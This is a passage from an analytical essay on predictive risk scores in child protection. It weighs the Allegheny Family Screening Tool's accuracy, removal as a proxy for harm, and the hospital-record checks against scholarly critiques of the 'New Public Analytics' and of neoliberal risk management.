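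The county's leadership chose that rule rather than deriving it from a calculation. When the top score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. A supervisor can override the default, though the 2019 rules required a written justification. For low scores, the default is to screen out. Before October 2019, this low-risk rule applied when the top score was 10 or lower and every child was at least 12, which covered only 4 percent of referrals. That month, the county extended it to scores of up to 12 and families whose children are all at least seven. For all other referrals, the screener sees a number on a bar that runs from green to red, and the software sets no default.

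The score is used only at the hotline. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the investigator and later caseworkers never see it. It is also not used for reports that state law requires the county to investigate.

### How often is the score right?

Developers usually measure a model's performance by its AUC. If children who entered care are randomly paired with children who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the child who entered care has the higher predicted probability. For Version 2 it was 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.77, so the model ranked about three in four pairs correctly. The ACLU's auditors got 0.74 when they refitted the model on slightly different data.

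The developers reported a higher AUC for Version 1, between 0.77 and 0.78, but later withdrew it as overstated. No child was in both the training set and the test set, but siblings could be split between them. Siblings share their parents' records and often enter care at the same time, so the test included children whose outcomes the model had, in effect, already been trained on. For Version 2, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same set.

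An AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across the whole range of scores. It does not measure how many of an agency's warnings will be wrong, which also depends on how common the outcome is and how many families the agency flags. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 referrals end in removal. A model flags 500 referrals as high risk, and 200 of those end in removal, so 300 of the warnings are wrong.

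| Invented example | Removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 8,700 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 flags, 300 (60 percent) are wrong, and the model misses 800 of the 1,000 removals. Its maker could still advertise 89 percent accuracy, because the model correctly leaves 8,700 of the 10,000 referrals unflagged. A model that flagged nobody would be 90 percent accurate. The flags do carry some information, since removal is four times as common among flagged families as among all families. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged family. An offer of childcare does little harm to the 300 families flagged wrongly, but an investigation may frighten them badly.

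The AFST flags a far larger share of referrals than the 5 percent in this example. The developers compared four methods of fitting the model by applying the high-risk rule to the test data. Two of the methods, random forest and XGBoost, combine hundreds of decision trees, each sorting cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Method | AUC | Referrals flagged | Flagged referrals that ended in removal | Removals that the flags caught |
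|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.64 | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| LASSO | 0.76 | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

LASSO was only slightly less accurate than a model built from hundreds of linked trees, and the developers preferred it partly because its list of weights is easier to install and check. That is a good reason when a model draws on so many databases.

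The LASSO row means that the rule would flag 238 of every 1,000 investigated referrals. In 113 of those, at least one child would enter care within two years, and in the other 125 none would. The rule would miss another 98 referrals that ended in removal. In the text of the same report, the developers give slightly different shares, with 43 percent of flags correct and 55 percent of removals caught. The low-risk rule made few mistakes but covered only 4.1 percent of referrals, and 7.6 percent of those ended in removal.

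In more than half of the cases the AFST flags as highest risk, no court removes a child from the family in the next two years. But hotline screeners need only a reason to investigate, not certainty, and staff who relied on their own judgment or a paper form also made many errors. The county says that before the AFST, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The model itself ranked those cases, so this comparison can't show that the model was right and the screeners wrong.

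A California study made a better comparison, between the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model rated most at risk and an equally large group rated "very high risk" on the state's manual form. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of the form's group. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations (33.0 against 12.8 percent) and more often had three further referrals (29.5 against 12.7 percent). Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, led the study, but the gaps are large and appear on all three measures. A model that can use every record on file does seem to sort families better than a short form.

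### Is removal the same thing as harm?

All these figures measure how well a model predicts what agencies and courts later did. Nobody has a list of the children who suffered abuse or neglect, so developers use a proxy target that agencies do record, such as removal. The county sometimes fails to distinguish removal from maltreatment. On its public web page, it describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years.

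Whether a child enters care, which the data record as a 1 or a 0, does not always match the child's risk of harm. A child who suffers serious harm that nobody discovers counts as a 0, as does a child whose violent stepfather moves out or whose mother gets treatment in time. Other children count as a 1 because they entered care, although they would have been safe at home. Perhaps the flat had no heating and the agency had no money to repair it.

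The worry is that such errors follow a pattern, which would bias the model, whereas random errors would only make it less precise. Suppose that one child in ten is in danger both in families with a jail record and in families without one, but that investigators are warier of families with a record and seek removal from 8 percent of them, compared with 4 percent of the others. A model fitted to those decisions will rate the families with a jail record as twice as risky. It will still pass its accuracy test, and even a high AUC will not reveal the bias, because the children in the test set entered care through the same decisions.

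The ACLU's auditors add that the tool can influence the outcome it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, removals usually follow an investigation, and those removals become training data for the next version. Allegheny has limited this feedback loop by withholding the score from investigators and judges, so it can't directly influence their decisions to remove a child. The loop remains, however, because they see only the families the hotline sends them.

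Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that there are "valid concerns" that such models predict how institutions respond and not the underlying risk. They still predict removal because true rates of maltreatment are very hard, perhaps impossible, to determine, which leaves only measures that the child protection system itself defines. Grimon and Mills describe removal as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files, even though workers have some discretion over it. Removal also needs a judge's order, which filters out some of the whims of individual caseworkers but not the habits that caseworkers and judges share.

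### The check against hospital records

The developers tested whether the score reflects more than the agency's behaviour by matching referral data to records from the UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. They checked whether children with high scores later came in with more injuries. The hospital does not decide who enters foster care, so its records come from outside the system that produced the outcome the score was trained to predict.

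The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that children under the high-risk rule had the same odds as everyone else.

| Hospital visit after a referral | Odds ratio, high-risk children against all others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.67 to 1.80 |
| Injury classed as abusive | 1.46 | 1.34 to 1.59 |
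| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.48 to 1.97 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.95 to 1.61 |

Cancer serves as a placebo test. Bad parenting does not cause cancer, so a score that measured danger at home should not be linked to it. The interval for cancer includes 1, which is consistent with no link, and the developers concluded that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

The results do not show that high scores are linked only with abuse. High scores were more strongly linked with injuries of any kind, including road accidents and bad reactions to medicines, than with abusive injuries. The placebo test also failed among children who were not Black, for whom high scores were linked with cancer (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.16 to 2.43). That link may be due to chance, since the developers ran a dozen such comparisons. It may also mean that high scores partly identify families who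 are poor, ill or frequent users of this hospital.

Children who met the high-risk rule were about three times as likely as other children to enter care, but their odds of an abusive injury were only about one and a half times as high. Some of this gap is expected, because most maltreatment is neglect and a neglected child often has no injury for a doctor to treat. Still, the score predicts the agency's decision to place a child in care better than it predicts abusive injuries seen at a hospital.

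*Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, described a later version of the study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020. It reported that high-risk children had abuse-related injuries at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for low-risk children, and that the researchers found no link between scores and cancer. The tenfold difference in injury rates is much larger than the earlier odds ratio, at least partly because it compares the top of the range with the bottom and leaves out the children in between. These injuries are so rare, even among high-risk children, that a high score is a very poor guide to whether a particular child will arrive at the hospital with one.

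Higher scores were also linked to more deaths and near-deaths. The developers counted cases that occurred more than 50 days after a referral and qualified for a formal review under state law. Each extra point on the score went with 0.074 more such cases per 1,000 children, so the risk for a child with a score of 20 was about 1.4 per 1,000 higher than for a child with a score of 1. The link is statistically solid, but an agency using the tool to identify these children in advance can expect hundreds of high scores for every such case.

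On balance, the hospital check counts against the claim that the AFST predicts only the agency's habits, because high scores correlate with real injuries recorded by people outside the agency. But the scores could still partly reflect those habits. A model that mixed real danger with institutional bias would also pass the check if the agency was right often enough.

Grimon and Mills distinguish how much risk a child faces from how much an investigation would reduce that risk. The model estimates only the level of risk, so even a score that measured harm perfectly would not show how much a visit would help. For example, a family may have a long file because the agency has visited many times, leaving little for another visit to achieve. Another family may have a short file and a problem that one visit could solve.

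### A less encouraging test in England

Most of the favourable evidence on accuracy comes from the people who built the tools. *Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?* (2020) reports a trial of predictive models in England by What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre that tests what helps children and families. The centre's researchers worked with four local councils and built the models from the councils' social care records. They built 32 models to predict eight outcomes, with several models for each outcome. Most of the outcomes concerned whether a child's case would later become more serious. Some models also used the text of social workers' reports and assessments.

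Before seeing any results, the researchers decided that a successful model had to reach an "average precision" of 65 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the average is taken over every possible threshold, from flagging a handful of children to flagging nearly all who are at risk. None of the 32 models met the standard. On average, six out of ten flags were wrong and the models missed four out of five of the children at risk, the same proportions as in the invented example above. Including the text of the reports did not improve the predictions.

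The contrast between Allegheny and England is smaller than it looks. The AFST's high-risk flags are wrong in about half of cases, not far from England's six in ten. The larger difference is that the AFST misses slightly under half of the children, while the English models missed four-fifths, but a tool that flags a quarter of all referrals will inevitably miss fewer. Precision also falls when an outcome is rare, whatever the quality of the model, so some of the English models faced a harder task. The English councils also had no equivalent of Allegheny's linked records on jail, probation and treatment. We can't tell from the published AUC whether the AFST would have met the English standard.

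The English researchers decided in advance how good a model would have to be before anyone should use it. The American developers in Allegheny County compared their methods with one another and chose the most practical, but they set no minimum accuracy for using a tool at all.

A large set of records does not guarantee a good model. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study from February 2026, tested models meant to identify abused and neglected children from health insurance claims. The models had "low-to-moderate accuracy", and the researchers advised against using them in place of human judgment.

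## What is the New Public Analytics?

Some critics of these tools object to the way of governing that the tools belong to, and would still object if the models were more accurate. They have taken a name for it from scholars of public administration, who have argued for decades about what happens when governments borrow methods from business. Child protection is only a small part of that argument.

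### New Public Management and its first successor

In the late 1980s the political scientist Christopher Hood coined the term "New Public Management" for the reforms of the Thatcher and Reagan years, which brought market mechanisms and private sector management methods into public services. *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (Yeung, 2023) traces these reforms to neoliberalism, particularly the belief that competition makes services cheaper and better. Reformers separated policy from operations. Politicians set the goals, and agency heads had more freedom to run their agencies but had to answer directly for the results. Where no real competitor existed, governments often added auditors and regulators to check performance against benchmarks. A child protection department run this way might pay a charity to find foster homes and judge it by the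 number of children it places each month.

Hood himself wrote in 2001 that the term had "outlived its analytic usefulness". Yeung considers the idea to have been exhausted by 2010, although performance contracts and similar practices survive.

Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and two colleagues had already announced a successor to New Public Management in 2006, in an article titled "New public management is dead—long live digital-era governance". They expected digital technology to reshape government and to help rejoin services that earlier reforms had split up. In *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) concede that the idea at first "tended to appear just as an antonym" of New Public Management, but add that it was never only that and that many commentators read the article without the accompanying book.

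Their theory has three strands. Digitalisation is the move from paper to digital records and processing. Reintegration concerns which level of government does what, and holism means joining services up around people's needs. A second wave followed the financial crisis of 2008, when governments short of money pushed services online. Some British departments had to cut their running costs by 20 to 40 percent. Britain and Australia also set up central digital units that took back work their governments had outsourced.

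The third wave, the subject of the 2023 article, comes from data science and artificial intelligence. Officials used to reduce a long encounter to a few entries on a form because keeping and analysing more was impractical. Cheap storage and machine learning now let an agency keep full text, images and video and search them again when a new question comes up. Dunleavy and Margetts call this "decompression". A child protection agency could analyse a caseworker's whole account of a visit instead of a tick in the box for neglect. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since adding the text of social workers' reports did not improve the English models.

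Dunleavy and Margetts are hopeful about most of this, but they describe risk models for individual cases as more controversial, such as those British and American local governments use to search for at-risk children. They want designers to use large, unbiased datasets, and they want governments to be open about their algorithms and review the ethics of using them.

The AFST depends on Allegheny County's linked records, which are a good example of joined-up government. In that respect, the AFST owes more to digital-era governance than to the New Public Management, which is relevant to critics' claims that such tools originated in market reforms.

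### Yeung gives the turn to prediction a name

A county could use linked records to find out whether reports of neglect rise when rents do, and then change its housing policy. The AFST instead uses such records to help decide how to respond to each incoming call. Veale and Brass (2019), in *Administration by Algorithm?*, identify this operational use as the new development. Earlier digital reforms aimed to make services more convenient and government more efficient, while the newer models help staff make day-to-day decisions rather than only providing general evidence for policy. Veale and Brass ask whether this is a smooth continuation of e-government or a different kind of challenge. They examine it at every level from national strategy to the "street-level" staff who deal with the public, and find reasons for concern about governments' skills, capacities and procedures when technical choices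 can have political consequences.

Yeung calls the wider movement, which she dates from about 2010, the New Public Analytics. She chose the name to echo the New Public Management, which she regards as its predecessor, and describes the movement as an emerging paradigm whose boundaries are still unsettled. It includes automated payments, chatbots that advise citizens, traffic planning, facial recognition and fraud detection. In the lecture, she includes children among the people whom governments score and sort by risk, along with migrants, benefit recipients and suspected terrorists, so predictive risk models for child protection are one of the movement's many applications.

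She thinks the movement grew mainly because the same technologies had succeeded in business. She also points to austerity, the belief that old administrative records are a valuable asset, officials' wish to look innovative, and consultants selling their products and services. Most of these factors fit New Zealand's plan to score newborns.

Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, also apply the New Public Analytics label to automated decisions in Australian social services. They draw on a ranking by Paul Henman, who considers such systems least risky when they recognise patterns, riskier when they sort people into categories, and riskiest when they predict what people will do. Child welfare scores both sort and predict, so they belong at the riskier end of his ranking.

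### Three scandals

Yeung opened her lecture with three cases in which automated systems caused great harm. In the first, the Dutch tax authorities began in 2013 to use an algorithm with self-learning elements to identify people suspected of benefits fraud. Its internal logic was hidden, and it ran without meaningful human oversight. The authorities could accuse parents of fraud over a small administrative error or a late payment and demand that they repay everything they had received. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. Several victims killed themselves, and more than a thousand children went into foster care.

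The system in this scandal looked for fraud and never estimated any child's risk of harm. The scandal was therefore not a failure of child protection software, although that last figure can make it look like one, and it is not evidence of how well or badly a tool like the AFST works. The figure also doesn't show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had never been accused.

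The second case is Australia's "robodebt". From 2016, an automated system matched income records against benefit payments, using assumptions that did not fit how earnings vary over time. Almost half a million people received unlawful demands for repayment. Yeung names the tax office as the responsible agency, but Bednarz and Zalnieriute place the scheme in the social security system, where a judge called it a "massive failure of public administration". In the third case, software in Arkansas assessed how much help disabled people needed at home. It classed a person with an amputated foot as having "no foot problems", which meant less help. Some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

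### The seven traits

Yeung expects any project of this kind to show seven traits to some degree. One is government through algorithms, which can be fixed rules or models that learn from data. The AFST uses both. A fitted model produces the score, and a fixed rule determines what happens when it is 18 or more.

Another trait is a foundation in data science, which Yeung contrasts with conventional statistics. A researcher using conventional statistics starts with a hypothesis and collects data to test it, whereas a data scientist building a predictive model uses a procedure to search whatever data exist for patterns. People judge the resulting tool by whether it is useful. Allegheny's developers used such a procedure to select from hundreds of inputs. They didn't first need a theory of why the time of a phone call, for example, should be related to foster care. This is a sensible way to build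 a ranking, but correlations don't reveal causes, so an agency can learn which families tend to lose their children without learning why.

These methods need data, which online companies can get by tracking their users continuously. Governments mostly depend on administrative records, which Yeung describes as episodic, incomplete and often wrong. Allegheny had this problem when faulty database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file. Yeung also lists automation, whether full or partial. The AFST is partly automated. It sets a default for the highest and lowest scores, which a person can override.

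Developers of such systems usually release a version early, see what goes wrong and revise it, an approach software companies call "agile". Allegheny's developers dropped a whole model and the benefit records in Version 2, and the revision removed real faults. But Yeung worries that constant revision erases the distinction between making a policy and carrying it out, so that programmers end up making policy "on the fly". For example, when the county widened its low-risk rule in October 2019, it changed which children's cases the hotline closes by default, though the change looks like an adjustment to a software setting. Allegheny has partly met the objection by letting the county's leadership set the thresholds for its high-risk rule.

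Such a system also includes the people who run it, and its designers set it up to produce the best result from its director's point of view. Yeung compares this to a navigation app that finds drivers the fastest route by sending them through a quiet neighbourhood, exposing residents to noise and danger. A child protection agency may want to find as many endangered children as possible with the staff it has. If it counts only the children it finds, its results will not show the distress of families it investigates needlessly. Parents also cannot take their case to a different child protection agency, as unhappy customers of a company can.

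The last trait is a focus on improving processes. Agencies promise faster, cheaper or more consistent decisions and declare no larger political aim. A company can fairly easily translate its wish for profit into a measurable target, but a public agency has several aims, and people disagree about them. Allegheny wanted consistent decisions, a fair distribution of resources, and better health and safety. A tool that serves one of these aims may do little for another.

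The AFST has all seven traits, but so would much other government software, and most of the traits would also apply to many insurance companies. Yeung offers the concept as an aid to investigation, and its breadth is useful for that purpose. But because the concept is so broad, calling a tool an example of New Public Analytics tells us little about whether the tool does harm.

### Five promises that nobody has to state

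Yeung thinks the technology appeals to governments partly because it comes with five political promises, usually unspoken. She suspects it would be hard to find a case with fewer than three. The table applies the five promises to Allegheny's tool, which she does not discuss.

| Tacit promise | What supporters expect | How well it fits the AFST |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines relieve people of laborious tasks | Well: software combines records that screeners have no time to read |
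| Datafication | Enough data will give reliable knowledge of people and predict what they do | Very well: this is the main argument for the tool |
| Smartness | The system senses change and adapts to it | Poorly: the cutoffs for each score stay fixed when the families change |
| Continuous experimentation | Constant revision produces better software | Fairly well: the developers have issued several versions |
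| Seamless user experience | The service is easy and pleasant, so people trust government more | Only for screeners, who see a single number or a label |

The commercial idea in the last row fits child protection awkwardly. Yeung quotes the consultancy McKinsey as wanting digital public services to be "delightful". But the user of a hotline system is the screener, and the family never sees the screen. An investigation would be unpleasant for the family whatever the interface.

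Yeung also reports doubts about some of the promises. The writer Astra Taylor prefers the word "fauxautomation", because automated systems still depend on human labour that the public doesn't see. The sociologist Judy Wajcman says that technology meant to reduce work brings "worse jobs". But Yeung's lecture set aside the question of whether the promises come true. The AFST's accuracy figures provide partial evidence on datafication. They show that the model ranks children usefully but is far from predicting reliably for any one family.

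### An ideology, or an empty tool?

Yeung suggests that the movement's ideology might be "neoliberalism with a techno-solutionist makeover". By neoliberalism she means ideas and policies that create markets and rely on market forces. Techno-solutionism, a term she takes from the writer Evgeny Morozov, is the belief that technology and markets together can solve public problems. Morozov writes, "Neoliberalism shrinks public budgets; solutionism shrinks public imagination." A government with this outlook would accept that money for social services is scarce and look for software to distribute what remains, and would be less likely to ask whether the services should have more.

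Yeung hedges the phrase, saying that it is too early to tie the movement to a single ideology and that she only "suspects" the description may help. Her caution is justified, because her evidence is mostly about the technology industry. One study she relies on analysed documents by and about digital elites. It can show what Silicon Valley entrepreneurs believe, but the officials who commission a risk score in Pittsburgh may have other reasons.

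Yeung claims more firmly that the New Public Analytics suffers from "substantive emptiness". The New Public Management's declared goal was efficiency, but its successor promises only "better" processes, which a government can use for almost anything. She worries that governments can pursue deeply political, even anti-democratic, projects while appearing only to modernise.

Yeung also warns that once an agency has gathered data, they are open to abuse. She describes a German database that helped local accommodation units provide refugees with food, clothes, shelter and medical care. Immigration authorities secretly used its records of when residents swiped their entry cards to find people they wanted to deport. Yeung also quotes the political scientist James C. Scott on a map that the Amsterdam statistics office drew in 1941 to show where the city's Jews lived. The Nazis used the map to round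 them up, but Scott observes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them.

In a milder example, employment services in many countries use statistical profiles to estimate who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Bednarz and Zalnieriute call a high-risk rating "sweet" when it opens the way to voluntary training and "bitter" when it forces someone into a punitive work programme. Mistakes matter more in the second case. In Flanders, a profiling tool was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly rate jobseekers as high risk if they were born abroad.

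The same is true of risk scores for children. The New Zealand team wanted a high score to lead to an offer of help that parents could refuse, whereas in Allegheny it normally leads to an investigation. A nearly identical model could support either policy. This makes it harder to call the technology itself neoliberal, since a generous welfare state could use a score to decide which families get grants first.

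A finished model still suits some uses better than others, because someone has chosen what it predicts. A model that predicts a child's removal from home, for example, is better suited to finding families to investigate than to finding families who need a larger flat. This is consistent with Yeung's argument that apparently technical design choices are often political, and that agencies usually make them in their own interests.

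Yeung is also concerned about who builds the systems. British public bodies spent £242 billion on outside suppliers in 2014–15, or 31 percent of public spending. In March 2020 the analytics company Palantir took a four-month contract for the health service's Covid-19 data store for £1. Extensions for £1 million and then £23 million followed, and by the time of the lecture many observers expected Palantir to win a contract worth £240 million. She draws on the legal scholar Jody Freeman, who considers outsourcing especially dangerous when quality is hard to specify, when the people affected are vulnerable, and when the motive seems ideological. Child protection meets the first two conditions. The concern applies more to a commercial product such as Rapid Safety Feedback than to the AFST, which university researchers built for a county that releases the weights on request.

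### Does the blame lie with the technology?

Two scholars replied to the lecture in the same journal. Kempeneer (2023), in *What is New About the New Public Analytics?*, agrees with much of Yeung's criticism but blames the New Public Management for more of the damage. She argues that many faults people attribute to data analytics come from older practices of breaking up public bodies, making them compete, steering them with incentives and demanding evidence-based policy. She would put less blame on new analytics and more on old political systems that use them in anti-democratic ways.

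The scandals partly support her. Software selected the Dutch parents, but a rule that punished a late payment as fraud would have been cruel even if human inspectors had applied it. Australia's false debts came from a bad assumption about income, which did not require machine learning. Bednarz and Zalnieriute add that earlier automation had made Australian social security more efficient and guarded against some of the worst errors as staff numbers fell. They blame the later disaster on a rush into digital services and failures of governance, design, ethics and law.

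It is less clear that market reforms were the cause. Harsh penalties for fraud are older than the 1980s, and governments don't need competition between agencies to impose them. Automation also had a separate effect, because clerks would have struggled to send unlawful demands to almost half a million people. Kempeneer's diagnosis only partly fits Allegheny. The county's leaders wanted decisions based on evidence, but they linked public records and kept control of the tool in a public department.

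The other reply, Keymolen (2023), in *New Public Analytics*, turns from data analytics to the human side of the new paradigm, treating technology as deeply connected with human life. At a hotline, a score's effect depends partly on the person who reads it. An account of the software alone would miss, for example, that Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

### How the term reached child welfare

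In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a study based on two years of fieldwork at an American agency, Saxena and Guha (2023) use the idea to criticise risk assessment directly. They begin with the joining up of public services, citing Veale and Brass. Once agencies could share data, policymakers and technologists tried to use it to improve high-stakes decisions, mostly through risk assessment algorithms. According to Saxena and Guha, these algorithms are mainly meant to recognise and reduce risk before harm occurs. They describe risk as a core concept of both this change in government and neoliberal economics.

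Saxena and Guha then define the New Public Analytics as a further shift in digital-era governance that embeds neoliberal principles in public administration. It concentrates on managing risk according to the characteristics of individual clients, "while driving attention away from structural and societal problems". For example, a hypothetical mother might have three earlier reports, a jail record and a flat without heating. A risk model would give her a high score, and an investigator would visit. In their account, the agency would then treat the mother as the risk, and nobody would ask why the landlord had left the whole building without heating.

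Saxena and Guha cite Yeung's 2018 article on "algorithmic regulation" for the name, not the lecture in which she set out the New Public Analytics. Ulbricht and Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation*, describe algorithmic regulation as a mode of social coordination and control. In the lecture, Yeung treats it as the form of governing on which the New Public Analytics, a whole movement of public sector reform, relies. Saxena and Guha support the claim about structural problems by citing Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* criticises the use of such tools on poor people; Emily Keddell, who wrote about the ethics of New Zealand's model; and Joanna Redden, Lina Dencik and Harry Warne, who studied data systems in child welfare. The part of the critique that matters most for child protection therefore comes from research on welfare services.

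They define the New Public Analytics by the management of individual risk, whereas Yeung describes a broad movement that includes chatbots and traffic planning. They also state a link with neoliberalism that she only suspects. Finally, they present the New Public Analytics as a later stage of digital-era governance, which Yeung mentions only as one of many labels scholars have used for government's use of information technology.

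The largest difference concerns structural causes. Saxena and Guha treat diverting attention from them as part of what defines the New Public Analytics. Yeung also discusses this diversion, but her main example is a phone app that let people track their friends' journeys home. The British Home Office supported the app after a police officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, and campaigners objected that it made women responsible for their own safety. Yeung says that presenting such apps as simple answers draws attention away from structural causes, and that scoring and ranking risks to distribute scarce resources similarly endorses the status quo. But she is not convinced by Dencik's claim that data-driven government inherently shifts responsibility onto individuals, because identifying risks through data analytics does not determine how a government should respond to them.

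Defining the New Public Analytics as something that draws attention away from housing or income makes that criticism look more settled than it is. We can tell from the AFST's design that it ranks families mainly on their own records, with a few exceptions such as a local poverty rate. But whether this has that effect depends on what officials, politicians and caseworkers do after they get the scores. To find out, we would need to know whether they paid attention to problems like unpaid heating bills before the tool was introduced, and whether they paid less afterward.

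Saxena and Guha also report a case that limits the scope of the critique. The agency they studied had a simple algorithmic tool that supported caseworkers' own judgment about children's trauma, and they credit it with better outcomes for families. The tool worked only because the agency invested heavily in the staff and services around it.

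## Is preemptive risk management neoliberal?

The title of Emily Keddell's 2015 article on New Zealand's model includes the question "Child abuse prevention or neo-liberal tool?" Keddell warned that the model could serve a neoliberal agenda by treating social problems as individual ones and narrowing the services families receive. She also suggested more ethical ways to use it.

Critics who call risk scores neoliberal usually object that the tools ration services after budget cuts, that governments treat families as future costs, that responsibility for poverty moves from the state to parents, and that private firms gain a place inside public services. Some of these complaints can apply to a tool when others don't, and some would also apply to governments that nobody calls neoliberal.

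Yeung uses the political theorist Jodi Dean's definition of neoliberalism, which centres on an "ideal of competition within markets". By that standard, neither a smaller budget nor a list that ranks families by need is neoliberal in itself. An argument that preemptive risk management is neoliberal has to show that it involves markets, competition or a deliberate retreat of the state.

### Prevention and preemption

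Preemption means acting on a prediction before the harm has happened. In *To Preempt a Thief*, the communication scholar Andrejevic (2017) contrasts it with prevention, using examples from policing. Prevention means finding out why people steal and trying to change those conditions. Andrejevic's book chapter *Pre-emption* gives poverty, education and employment as examples. Preemption means using patterns to predict where the next theft is likely and sending an officer there, which doesn't require knowing why people steal. In Santa Cruz, California, a policeman eating lunch in a car park caught two women trying to break into cars. He was there because software had put the car park on that shift's list.

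He thinks the two approaches compete for money and political attention. A US federal grant programme that had supported community crime prevention shrank after 2001, and in 2004 the government replaced it with one that focused on equipment and training.

Redden, Dencik and Warne (2020), in *Datafied child welfare services*, apply this argument to child protection. They describe the reasoning behind risk scores as actuarialism, which calculates a risk and attributes it to a person's characteristics and behaviour. A car insurer does the same when it charges a 19-year-old more without asking why young drivers crash. In their view, an agency that reasons this way responds to what could happen and no longer asks why or how. They see this as a continuation of neoliberal administration.

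The comparison with policing has limits. An officer in the right car park can stop a theft as it begins, but a caseworker acting on a two-year forecast can't step in at the moment a child is hit. To make the child safer, she has to change something in the household, perhaps by arranging drug treatment or childcare, or by getting a violent partner to leave. So even a preemptive agency has to think about the causes of harm once the visit starts, and what it can do depends on which of them it has the money and legal power to address.

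### Three English systems

Redden and colleagues based their argument on systems in Bristol, Hackney and Manchester. They interviewed five managers and developers and ten people from civil society organisations, and sent 423 freedom of information requests to local authorities across the United Kingdom.

| | Bristol | Hackney | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Integrated Analytical Hub | Early Help Profiling System | Research & Intelligence Database |
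| Data | 35 datasets on about 54,000 families | Records from several agencies on people already in contact with a professional | 16 datasets in 2016, going back five years |
| What staff received | A score for every young person's risk of sexual exploitation, with a paragraph explaining it | Monthly reports on the families the model rated most in need | Family records, and charts of the connections between people |
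| Prediction for individuals or families | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who built it | The council | Xantura, a private company | IBM, with changes by the council |

Hackney cancelled its pilot in late 2019. Tower Hamlets tried and dropped a similar Xantura system, and Thurrock was still testing one when the study came out.

All three councils introduced their systems partly because of the Troubled Families Programme. The British government launched it in 2012, partly in response to the 2011 riots, which it blamed on poor parenting. It set aside £448 million for the first phase and £920 million for the second, which aimed to help 400,000 families by 2020. To qualify for the second phase, a family had to meet two of six criteria, including crime, truancy, unemployment, domestic abuse and health problems. Councils also had to show that the families they identified had made lasting improvements. A council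 that could not match its school records with its crime and benefit records would have struggled to claim the money.

Redden and colleagues learned a lot about why councils wanted the systems but little about what happened to families, and they found no comprehensive assessment of the predictive systems' effects. Hackney's developers said they could check their predictions but could not track the effects of their alerts because councils had no baseline for comparison. Manchester, which did not make predictions about individual families, invested in measuring its Troubled Families work and said it had learned more about what does and doesn't help families.

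### Rationing after the cuts

The argument that the tools ration services is based on budget cuts. Spending on children's services in England fell by about 20 percent in real terms over roughly the decade to 2018. Some councils cut early help that they knew could keep families out of crisis so that they could pay for services for families already in crisis. Redden and colleagues argue that councils turned to data systems to target their remaining resources. They add that this targeting moves away from a welfare state designed to secure rights and makes a smaller state look reasonable.

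There is good evidence that money was a motive. Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019) report in *The 'golden view'* that central government had cut its funding to some English councils by up to 60 percent since 2010. People in all six of their case studies, which covered policing and health as well as child welfare, said they needed new data systems to cope. A manager in Bristol said there was "far too much traffic coming through" and that better decisions would let the council use its resources more wisely.

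Cuts were one reason managers wanted to link records. Another was that agencies had failed to share what they knew about children who later died, such as Victoria Climbié and the toddler known as Baby P. The ambition was older than austerity, which made it more urgent and gave it a new justification. The law that provided for ContactPoint, England's national children's database, dated from 2004, well before the financial crisis.

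It is also unclear how much the scores were used for rationing. Dencik and colleagues found little, if any, evidence of how the systems affected the distribution of resources, and many interviewees could not name concrete measures that had followed. A council might buy a rationing tool and still make decisions as it did before.

Even if the scores did ration help, that would not make them neoliberal. A public hospital with a waiting list rations operations, and a hotline with 30 investigators and 100 reports has to ration visits. Redden and colleagues' point about rights is stronger for early help than for investigations, which no family claims as a right. Suppose a council closes a children's centre that any parent could walk into, and instead sends a worker only to families that a model flags. Parents have lost a service they could ask for, and a few of them get a visit they did not request.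 The closure caused that loss, though the model may have made the closure easier to defend.

### Families as future costs

The clearest example of governments treating families as future costs is New Zealand, where officials spoke of "million-dollar kids". According to Redden and colleagues, the political rhetoric behind England's Troubled Families programme similarly blamed the high cost of social services on a small number of families. In Denmark, Ratner and Elmholdt (2023), in *Algorithmic constructions of risk*, found that the early intervention strategy of Gladsaxe, a municipality that planned to score families, cited the economist James Heckman's work on the high returns from investing in early childhood.

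In all these cases, costs are part of the justification for the programme but not part of the score. New Zealand's model predicted substantiated maltreatment, while the AFST and the Danish models predicted removal. A model that treated families as costs would predict how much each child will cost the state, and it would pick out different children. For example, it would rank a boy who is safe at home but has an expensive disability above a girl whose parents neglect her badly but who will never go to prison or claim much in benefits. A model trained to predict maltreatment should rank the girl higher, provided that somebody has recorded signs of her neglect.

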